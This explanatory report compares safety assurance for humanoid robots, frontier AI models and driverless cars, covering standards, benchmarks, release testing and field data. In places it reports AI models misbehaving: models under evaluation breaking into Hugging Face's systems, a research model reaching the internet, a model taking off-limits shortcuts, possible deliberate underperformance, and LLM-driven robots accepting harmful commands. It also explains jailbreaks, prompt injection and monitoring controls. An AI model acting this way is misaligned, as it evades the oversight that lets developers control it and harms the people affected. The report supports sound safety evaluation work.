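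In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility Robotics says it has solved cooperative safety, but there is little public evidence yet to test that claim. Claims Journal reports that Agility's Digit robot has worked more than 65,000 hours and now operates at nine customer sites, but that earlier models had to work behind barriers. Those hours are good evidence of how often the robot breaks down or falls, but limited evidence of how it behaves when a person walks up to it. The article also says that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels. Agility told the US Senate in testimony that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data".

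Agility is also adding safeguards outside the robot. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that FORT Robotics will supply a handheld stop control and systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors. External sensors could spot a person the robot cannot see. Like any emergency stop, the handheld control only supplements other protections. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, probably before the main safety standard for robots of its kind is ready.

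### The state of the standards

According to the ISO proposal, that standard is needed because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots leaves out the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots does not apply to industrial workplaces. This means that none of the three fully covers a humanoid in a warehouse.

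ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots on legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part will cover integrating the robot into a workplace, so a warehouse will not be able to rely on Part 1 alone to set up a safe installation.

In June 2026 ISO listed Part 1 as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning the committee's members were reviewing it. A draft for wider comment normally comes next, followed by final approval. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication in about mid-2028. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that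 the standard was still unpublished and that ISO had not announced a date.

For robots used outside industry, the relevant standard is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. A revision widens its title from personal care robots to service robots and covers both personal and commercial use. The final draft was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticised the draft in an interview with IEEE Spectrum (2026), saying that it deals with identifying hazards and assessing risk but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement.

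The last of these complaints seems the weakest, because ISO standards are voluntary and enforcement is up to governments. The other two are more serious, because without a common limit or test, two makers could follow the same standard and accept very different levels of force or chances of a fall. A buyer would then have to read each maker's risk assessment to find out which robot was safer.

In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Laboratories can test a finished product against it, so makers of consumer robots have a definite standard to meet. The standard is not intended for humanoids built for factory work.

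The IEEE study group looked for what these efforts still lack, and Prather and Keller describe gaps in three areas. The first is classification. Their survey found more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, and no shared way to determine which rules apply to which models. The second is stability, which they call the critical bottleneck because makers lack agreed measures and tests for it. The third is how people respond to humanoids. A robot that looks human may lead people to expect human understanding, so a worker might step in front of it, assuming it has seen them. A designer working from ISO 12100 would have to treat that as foreseeable misuse.

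The group suggests that the standards body ASTM should lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds. This division would be practical, but each body would depend on the others, because a stability threshold is of little use until there is an agreed way to measure stability. Academic research may not fill the gap in standards quickly either. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards.

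China is trying to write standards on a larger scale. A government draft from August 2026 calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for testing robots and grading their abilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). By October the market regulator had approved six national standards, including one on how robots perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). That perception standard's number begins with GB/T, which marks it as recommended, so makers do not automatically have to follow it.

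The number of standards is a poor guide to how strict they will be, and many of them concern terminology, interfaces or performance. Xinhua reports that a separate government programme aims for regular use of humanoids in typical settings by the end of 2026 and for the capacity to deploy 10,000 of them. Many of these robots could therefore be at work before there are standards for testing them.

### Why a list of failures does not work for learned behaviour

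A conventional safety analysis starts with a list of the ways each part can fail. A contactor can weld shut or fail to close, and a cable can break or touch another cable. For each failure, the engineer works out what the machine would do and looks up how often the failure happens. The list can be nearly complete because each part does only a few things.

A learned policy is robot control software that engineers train from data instead of writing as explicit rules. For example, a developer might record people folding laundry and train a neural network to turn camera images into similar movements. The result is a very large set of numbers, none of which stands for "do not close the gripper on a hand". If the robot mistakes a child's hand for a sock, no part has broken and the software has run as it always does, but its training has led to the wrong movement.

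To assess a robot that learns, an engineer would have to list situations instead of parts, and a home or a warehouse can produce more situations than anyone could list. A small change in lighting or clothing might turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Retraining can correct one mistake but alter the robot's behaviour elsewhere, so test results for one version may not hold for the next.

Engineers often avoid having to certify a learned policy by leaving it out of the safety argument. A robot arm can run on learned software inside a fence because opening the gate cuts the power, whatever the software is doing. The company can then change the software without having to prove the new version harmless. This approach does not work for a walking robot that balances using a learned policy, because the safety argument depends on that policy keeping the robot upright. Without a fence, the safety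 argument also depends on the software that detects people.

A new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to cover AI in safety functions. Agility Robotics, which is contributing to it, argues that makers should measure how well the AI performs, including how well the system detects the AI's failures. It also argues that they should monitor robots at work for unanticipated conditions and gradual loss of performance. Such monitoring is sensible, but it means that some of the evidence arrives only after people are already working beside the robot.

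### Tests of whether a model recognises danger

A robot that stays within every force limit can still do harm, for example by leaving a pan of hot oil where a child can reach it or by carrying out a dangerous instruction. Developers increasingly use general AI models to interpret instructions and plan a robot's actions, so researchers have begun to test whether those models recognise physical danger.

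The best-known test is Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark. Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, published the first version and also tried to make models safer by giving them a written set of rules. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

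- **Injury:** the model gets a scenario based on real injury reports and answers questions such as which injury is most likely.
- **Constraints:** the model gets the limits of a particular robot, such as how much force it may use, and has to respect them in the situation shown.
- **Video:** the model watches AI-generated video in which a danger develops and has to recognise it.

*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, summarises the main result of the test. Every leading model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to consider the robot's limits, the physics and an image together.

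Jindal and colleagues want such models eventually to meet the standards behind performance levels. Level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a robot faced one safety-critical decision an hour, its model would have to get fewer than one in a million decisions dangerously wrong, compared with 300,000 in a million on this test. The comparison is rough, because a benchmark can concentrate on difficult cases and many broken constraints would not injure anybody. Still, better models alone seem unlikely to close a gap this large soon, which is a reason to keep a separate protective stop wherever possible.

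The models in that study are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 with the latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. One model does the reasoning and calls another to move the robot, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The benchmark measures whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

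Google DeepMind describes the new reasoning model as its safest so far at following safety constraints and at noticing people nearby. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* adds that the model stops the robot when a person is close and lets it resume only when the space is empty. Google had also called an earlier version, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, its safest robotics model. "Safest so far" compares a model with its predecessors without giving its failure rate. Humanoid.guide notes that the release contains no independent test results.

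The benchmark also tests only one part of the robot. A model may correctly issue a stop command that the legs fail to carry out. *ARC* notes that ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify the whole system or determine what a robot is allowed to do at a particular site.

Hundt and colleagues (2024) looked at a wider range of harm in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They gave language models robot tasks, such as deciding how close to stand to somebody, which facial expression to show and whom to help in a rescue, and varied the description of the person. The models' responses differed according to traits such as disability, religion and nationality. For example, the models labelled "mute" people untrustworthy but not "able-bodied" people.

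The researchers then gave the models harmful instructions in everyday language. The models accepted some dangerous or illegal ones, including an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid. These tests show what a model would agree to, but a real robot might lack the skill to carry out the instruction or have other protections. The paper first appeared in June 2024, so current models may well refuse the same requests. A company would need to repeat the tests on the model it uses, and whenever it changes that model.

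Hundt and colleagues also cite earlier research in which a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. That would be physically dangerous in a robot that protects people by detecting them. The average detection rate could be high even if some workers were at much greater risk than others, so a maker should report the rate separately for different groups of people, clothing and postures.

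### What a CE mark or a "certified" label covers

Makers can truthfully describe a humanoid as certified in several ways, most of which cover less than a buyer might assume.

| Claim | What it means | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| CE mark | The manufacturer declares that the product meets the EU laws that apply to it | Whether an outside body tested it, and whether it is safe for other uses |
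| Certified component | One part, such as a safety controller, meets its own standard | How the rest of the robot responds to that part |
| Performance level | One safety function rarely fails dangerously | Hazards that this function does not address |
| Certified quality management | The company follows a documented process | Whether this robot is safe |

The CE mark is the most easily misunderstood. It is the manufacturer's legal declaration that a product meets all the EU product laws that apply to it, including those on radio equipment and electrical interference. For most machines, the manufacturer can do the conformity assessment itself. A buyer should therefore ask for the declaration of conformity, which lists the laws and standards behind the mark. A buyer should also ask which standards an "ISO certified" claim refers to, because ISO writes standards but does not certify products.

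The maker of a walking robot cannot yet base its declaration of conformity on a finished standard for the hazard of falling. Le Fil Robotique summarises a guide to five ISO texts meant to cover the safety of humanoids and legged robots, none of which ISO had published at the time. The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 regardless. A maker can still meet the law by assessing the risks and justifying its own solution, so a CE mark on a humanoid can be legitimate. The buyer then depends on the quality of the maker's argument, which outsiders may never see.

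Even a well-founded declaration applies only to the use that the maker assessed. According to Le Fil Robotique, the same humanoid can fall under different standards on a production line and in a service job. A company that moved its warehouse humanoid to the reception desk would need a new assessment, because visitors are untrained and may include children.

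## How does an AI developer test a model before release?

The developer of a general AI model can't assess it for a specific use the way the maker of a humanoid robot can, because people may use the same model to write software, ask about a rash and plan a holiday. Developers therefore start by choosing a few kinds of severe harm. They then work out what abilities a model would need to contribute to each, and test for those abilities.

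### Choosing risks and setting thresholds

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI uses a general risk assessment to decide which abilities to track and what level of each would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. It rated Astra in three categories: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement (roughly, how much a model could speed up AI research). In biology, a model counts as High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It counts as Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering cycle without human involvement.

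How closely a company examines a risk depends partly on whether it knows how to measure it. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its assessment of harmful manipulation, such as influence campaigns run with a model's help, is still at an early stage. For chemical and biological risks, OpenAI mostly tests biological abilities, because biological threats could do more damage, and uses the results to rate both.

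A threshold describes what a model can do, which is only one part of risk. The developer also has to judge how many people would attempt an attack and how many would succeed, and it has no data comparable to the failure rates engineers use.

### From a threshold to a test score

No test can directly measure "meaningful help to a novice". OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially the unwritten know-how that people pick up by doing the work and the ability to find out why an experiment failed. It therefore asks the model questions about laboratory problems and compares its score with experts' scores. Three of the four tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gave these results:

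| Test | Score to beat | Astra | Astra, with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments | 31% (about the 80th percentile of 36 experts) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on faulty lab protocols | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |

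OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous questions, so a low score can mean that the model declined to answer. The last column therefore shows an upper limit, which is the score if every refusal is counted as correct. On the 60-question test, Astra answered 38 questions correctly, below the 48 needed, but adding the 16 it refused or only partly answered raises its score to 54. Its real ability lies somewhere between 38 and 54.

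Astra also beat the score on the fourth test. That made three passes out of four, so OpenAI treated the model as High. It acknowledged that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that studies of people working in real laboratories could still change the conclusion. Treating the model as High is a reasonable precaution, since a mistake would lead to some unnecessary safeguards.

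The finding that Astra is below Critical matters more, because it allows OpenAI to do less, but the evidence for it is weaker. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests for that level, three of which were new. All four concern biological prediction and design, such as predicting how a change to a protein affects what it does, so they are weak evidence about the other way to reach Critical, which is completing the whole engineering cycle without a person.

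A company could have every element common to companies' safety frameworks and still draw a conclusion that its tests do not support. Comparing the frameworks, as METR did by identifying their common elements, would not reveal this gap.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

OpenAI describes its evaluation results as a lower bound on a model's abilities. A different prompt, extra training, a longer run or better software around the model could reveal abilities that the tests missed. Testers therefore try several prompts, give the model tools and let it work in steps. They may also remove its safeguards. OpenAI has had outside organisations test models for cyber and biological abilities both with and without safeguards, because refusals can hide a model's abilities.

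A benchmark can also overstate a model's ability if its answers were in the training data, because the model may be remembering them instead of solving the problems. Developers call this contamination. A model could instead underperform on purpose, and OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra doing so.

### Attacking the safeguards

Once a model has a dangerous ability, safety depends on its safeguards, which red teamers try to break. To stop people from using its models for cyberattacks, OpenAI trains them to refuse, runs classifiers (programs that look for dangerous requests and answers), and searches for abusive accounts afterwards.

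The first layer is vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. One of OpenAI's tests uses a fixed set of jailbreaks written by other AI models. Half come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use in training, to check whether Astra learned to resist jailbreaks in general or only to recognise familiar ones. In a second test, the attacker reads each answer and adapts. Astra passes only if it gives no dangerous help across a set number of attempts.

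The second test is closer to a real attacker's situation, as some arithmetic shows. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with ten tries would get past Astra's refusals at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

For Sol the figure is above 99%. This is only a rough guide, because attackers learn from their failures and so real attempts are not independent. Comparisons with older models can also mislead. OpenAI points out that the prompts in its fixed set were written to defeat earlier models, so those models were bound to do worse on it.

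The classifiers should stop many of the attacks that get past the model. If they miss 5% of those, the two layers together would let through 0.085 × 0.05, or about 0.4%, of attacks. This holds only if the layers fail for different reasons. A request disguised as harmless programming work might fool both, which would be a common-cause failure like those in a robot's safety circuit. A developer that multiplies failure rates without checking for this will underestimate the risk.

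Testers also look at attacks on the user. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read and follow. In OpenAI's automated tests, resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% with Sol to 99.79% with Astra, so failures fell from about 38 per thousand to about two. Even that rate could matter to a company whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day.

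The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls methods for protecting advanced models "nascent" in its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which describes each approach and its known limitations.

### Judging the remaining risk and publishing the results

The developer then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's standard for release requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". To judge this, it draws on its evaluations, outside research, experts, experience with earlier models and investigations of incidents. Unlike the performance level of a robot's emergency stop, this judgement does not include a failure rate.

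Outsiders can read some of the evidence in the system card. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI would start publishing Safeguards Reports, on how well its protections work, alongside its existing capabilities reports. OpenAI planned to use both kinds of report when deciding whether to deploy a model.

A developer may revise a card after launch. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI expanded the limitations listed in the card's section on alignment, which covers whether the model acts as its developers intend. It added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

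### What a crossed threshold requires

Safety frameworks differ in what they require of a company. The table compares three developers' 2025 policies. The entries for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from *All the lab's AI safety plans*, and the Anthropic entry concerns the risk of a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

| Company | What it has to do | What the rule leaves open |
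|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Have safeguards in place before deployment at High, and already during development at Critical | How strong the safeguards must be |
| Anthropic | Write a case that identifies the most immediate risks and explains how it has reduced them to an acceptable level | What level is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | Prepare a response plan once a model reaches an "alert threshold", and have an internal council approve it | What the plan must contain |

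OpenAI's rule is the most definite about when safeguards must be in place. An outsider can check whether they existed on a given date, although perhaps not whether they were good enough. Anthropic's rule requires the company to argue that the model is safe, not just report that no test went wrong. Google DeepMind's rule mainly sets a procedure, so its strictness depends on the people who approve the plan.

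These obligations can change. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the adjustment does not raise overall risk. Companies also revise the frameworks themselves, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have changed theirs since 2025.

### The release of Astra

OpenAI's Astra went through this whole process in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It based this on a few days of internal evaluations and expert opinion.

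A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, and Astra scored 100%. The company was worried that Astra might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that researchers had disclosed more recently, which Astra was less likely to have seen. These flaws were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra did far better than Sol on this test too, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

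Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. For the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer when someone opened a file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

A working attack is stronger evidence than a failed test, because it proves that the ability exists. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, since the first condition refers to "many" systems and the public account describes attacks on only a few. It chose the more cautious reading and rated Astra as Critical.

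The rating required safeguards against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions on its own. The model could take such actions even before anyone outside the company had access, so OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them and monitored all work in which the model used tools, with staff on call to stop it. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and only a limited group could use it at first. OpenAI paused any work that did not yet meet these rules.

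In one alignment test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard or impossible hacking tasks with a tempting shortcut through off-limits systems. Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In another, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 programming tasks from its own staff. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Both results are encouraging, but they compare Astra with a model that performed badly on the first test. The number of flags is also unstated, so Astra's total could still be high.

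OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, but did not give the public all the abilities that testers had measured. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that users could do defensive work, such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked them from creating attacks. A small group of testers got the advanced abilities first, and other defenders were to get them later through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version that refuses more requests.

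The same model therefore poses different risks depending on who uses it. The risk from public use depends mainly on whether the blocks work, while the risk from use by the defenders in Daybreak Blue depends mainly on whether OpenAI has chosen the right people. OpenAI also expects the blocks to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

### Why checks begin before release

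In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not released the main model involved and did not plan to, so a review just before release would not have covered it.

eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models under evaluation reached real organisations' systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, draws a similar lesson for the whole industry. In AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute says that risks now emerge earlier, "during AI development itself". Earlier checks are not free, however. eWeek puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's monitoring during development at 20%.

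OpenAI now requires safety reviews before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards. The details below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Only a computing environment cut off from the internet | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can follow what the model is doing |
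| Staff use | The internet, the company's messages and its source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | More safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing |
| Public release | Many more users, tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse | None, but monitoring continues |

During research, OpenAI isolates the model because it does not yet trust the model's alignment to prevent harm. Isolation becomes impractical once employees want the model's help with real work, so the protections change. OpenAI calls ending the isolation a large change in risk, since the model can then affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products.

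Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of past programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. Before public release, OpenAI also reviews the alarms its monitors raised while staff used the model. These alarms come from real work, so they may reveal problems that an artificial test would miss.

In September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI now stops a job automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It has also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A robot engineer would count the whole delay as stopping time, because a machine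 can do harm until it stops.

### Safety cases

The quality of a review depends on the argument that the reviewers receive. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment "in a given context", so an argument that a model is safe for staff to use may not hold for the public. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged governments to encourage companies to write safety cases and to consider using them to check whether companies follow future rules.

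In its September guidelines, OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases.

According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the document should cover how OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it, and monitors it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run.

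Two of the rules apply after training has started. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alarm in time, much as a well-designed gate switch stops the robot if the switch itself fails. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must begin pausing every run that relied on that safety case.

The dissenting report may be the most useful of these ideas, because people who have spent months on a model can easily overlook its weaknesses. However, the dissenter works for the same company and may hesitate to hold up an important project. The guidelines are also new, and OpenAI was still putting them into practice when it published them, so there is little evidence yet of how often a dissent changes a decision.

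### Testing a product built on someone else's model

Many companies do not train a model but build a product on one that they rent. They are in a similar position to the integrator who buys a robot arm and adds a gripper. Take an online pharmacy that wants an assistant, built on Astra, to answer questions about orders and medicines. Its staff could start with the system card, but the card would leave several of their questions open:

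- **Are the answers right for this pharmacy?** OpenAI measures whether Astra's answers comply with OpenAI's own policies. It has not seen the pharmacy's instructions to the model, its stock list or its rules on prescriptions.
- **How often will the assistant make a mistake?** OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for its main safety tests and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.
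- **What will the safeguards do?** OpenAI ran those tests without the surrounding protections. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review a task that the misalignment monitor has paused. In a product that another company builds on the model, the task simply stops.
- **Can the pharmacy follow the model's reasoning?** AISI found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The pharmacy's conversations are very different, but it should check before relying on the summaries.
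- **Are the figures still correct?** OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after the launch because it had set up the test wrongly.

The pharmacy therefore needs tests of its own. It might collect 300 real customer questions and have two pharmacists agree on what a good answer to each must contain. Some should be questions the assistant ought to pass on to a pharmacist, such as one about a child who has swallowed tablets. Dangerous mistakes matter more than the average score, because good answers to other questions do not make up for one wrong dose. The pharmacy should repeat the tests whenever it changes the assistant's instructions or OpenAI changes the model.

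To check for misuse, testers might try to get a prescription medicine without a prescription, see another customer's orders or hide instructions in an uploaded letter. The best fix is often outside the model. If the software can only open the orders of the customer who has logged in, no jailbreak can make the assistant reveal anyone else's. This is equivalent to inherently safe design in a machine, while an instruction telling the model to keep orders private is closer to a warning sign. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that classifiers and monitoring of users may also be relevant to companies in this position.

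Finally, the pharmacy can release the assistant in stages, first to its staff, then to 1% of customers and then to more. Suppose the assistant would handle 20,000 conversations a day at full scale and makes a certain dangerous mistake in one conversation out of 1,000. That would be 20 mistakes a day. In the 1% trial it would be one every five days on average, which limits the harm but also makes the mistake harder to notice. A week's trial would cover 1,400 conversations, and the chance that the mistake never occurred in them would be 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰, or about 25%. Somebody would also have to read the conversations, because a customer who gets a wrong dose may not realise it.

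## How much testing is enough to predict safety in use?

The rarer a failure is, the more testing it takes to show that a product is safe from it. Fatal crashes are so rare that a company could test a driverless car for years and still not know whether it kills fewer people than human drivers do. Companies therefore also run simulations, count less serious events and release products gradually. AI models are also hard to test because they may behave differently when they recognise a test.

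### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a product fails in a fraction r of trials. If the trials are independent, its chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. A tester who wants to claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is below r needs enough trials to bring that chance down to 1 − C. With fewer, a product that fails at rate r could too easily pass by luck. For small r, the number of trials is about

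n = −ln(1 − C) / r

To show with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure. The required number of uses is −ln(0.05), which is almost exactly 3, divided by the failure rate the tester wants to rule out.

Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show a rate no worse than that, driverless cars would have to cover

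3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The distance needed depends heavily on what the tester wants to show. The figures below of 275 million and 8.8 billion miles come from the report, and the others follow from the same statistics.

| Claim about the cars | Result of the test drive | Miles needed |
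|---|---|---|
| No more injuries than with human drivers, 95% confidence | No injuries | 3.9 million |
| No more deaths, 50% confidence | No deaths | 64 million |
| No more deaths, 95% confidence | No deaths | 275 million |
| No more deaths, 95% confidence | One death | 435 million |
| The death rate to within 20%, 95% confidence | About 96 deaths | 8.8 billion |

The car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for components, but at that level a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would have an even chance of passing. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to meet the requirement in the last row. Kalra and Paddock point out that safer cars are harder to test, because they have fewer failures to count.

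Predicting everyday robot errors takes much less testing. The robot described earlier, which gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right, makes 100 errors a day. Showing that it is at least that good takes only 300 correct movements in a row, or about 45 minutes of work. A hospital might want no more than one error a year. To show that, the robot would have to work for three years without an error, because the test must last about three times as long as the average time between errors that the tester wants to prove.

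Agility's Digit robots have worked 65,000 hours, which is too little experience to prove that a safety function meets performance level d. That level requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even if no safety function had failed dangerously in those 65,000 hours, they would rule out only rates above about one failure in 22,000 hours. The rate can't be calculated for a learned policy either, because the policy has no parts with known failure rates.

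The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the product stays the same, and these assumptions are often wrong in practice. After a software update, a company might therefore have to start counting trials from zero again, unless it can show that its old evidence still applies to the new version.

### How Waymo approves a new version

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, has described in unusual detail how it handles this problem. Its standard for release is the "absence of unreasonable risk". *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains that Waymo treats each release decision as a prediction, which it later checks against data from the road. A second Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), sets out twelve criteria for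 making that prediction. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies them before it releases safety-relevant software, enters a new kind of area or introduces a new vehicle.

Six of the criteria show how the method works:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Responses to dangerous situations that other road users cause | A model of a sober driver who is watching the danger |
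| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles, by severity | Human crash rates and earlier versions |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in groups of test scenarios and on the road | Minimum scores and target rates |
| High-severity risks | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up | Required coverage and performance |
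| Field safety | Problems that appear during service | Risks that Waymo has already accepted |

The other six cover system faults, cybersecurity, written requirements, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, known bugs and unresolved risks.

Testing against the first criterion takes fewer miles because the test team creates rare events on purpose. A car might drive for months before another driver suddenly turns across its path, but a team can stage or simulate that turn hundreds of times. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo used such tests before it began driverless service in San Francisco and Phoenix. The tests cover cases where someone else does something surprising and the Waymo has to respond. A car could do well in them and still cause trouble by behaving surprisingly itself, so Waymo needs other criteria to cover its car's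 own behaviour.

The second criterion uses near misses, which are far more common than crashes. Waymo combines real collisions with simulations of what would have happened in slightly different circumstances, for example if a test driver had not taken over. A few million miles of driving can then yield a usable estimate, but only if the simulation correctly predicts which near misses would have become crashes.

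Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause. The simulations cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would have, because they cover only crashes that human drivers had.

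Waymo does not combine the twelve results into one number. Favarò and colleagues say that a fully quantitative total is not yet achievable for such a complex system, so senior staff weigh the results together. They seldom reject a version because of one poor indicator, although single events have blocked releases. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them for a version that falls short. The 2025 paper describes what Waymo measures but omits the targets.

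Approval also sets the conditions of the release. Waymo can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog, send the new version to a few cars first, and limit the miles the fleet may drive in each city. The mileage limit caps the harm if the safety prediction is wrong. Suppose a company's tests rule out a rate above one serious crash per million miles. If it lets the new version drive 200,000 miles before a review, it should expect at most 0.2 serious crashes.

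### Checking the prediction against real crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its published differences and percentages imply roughly these totals:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
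| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |

Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

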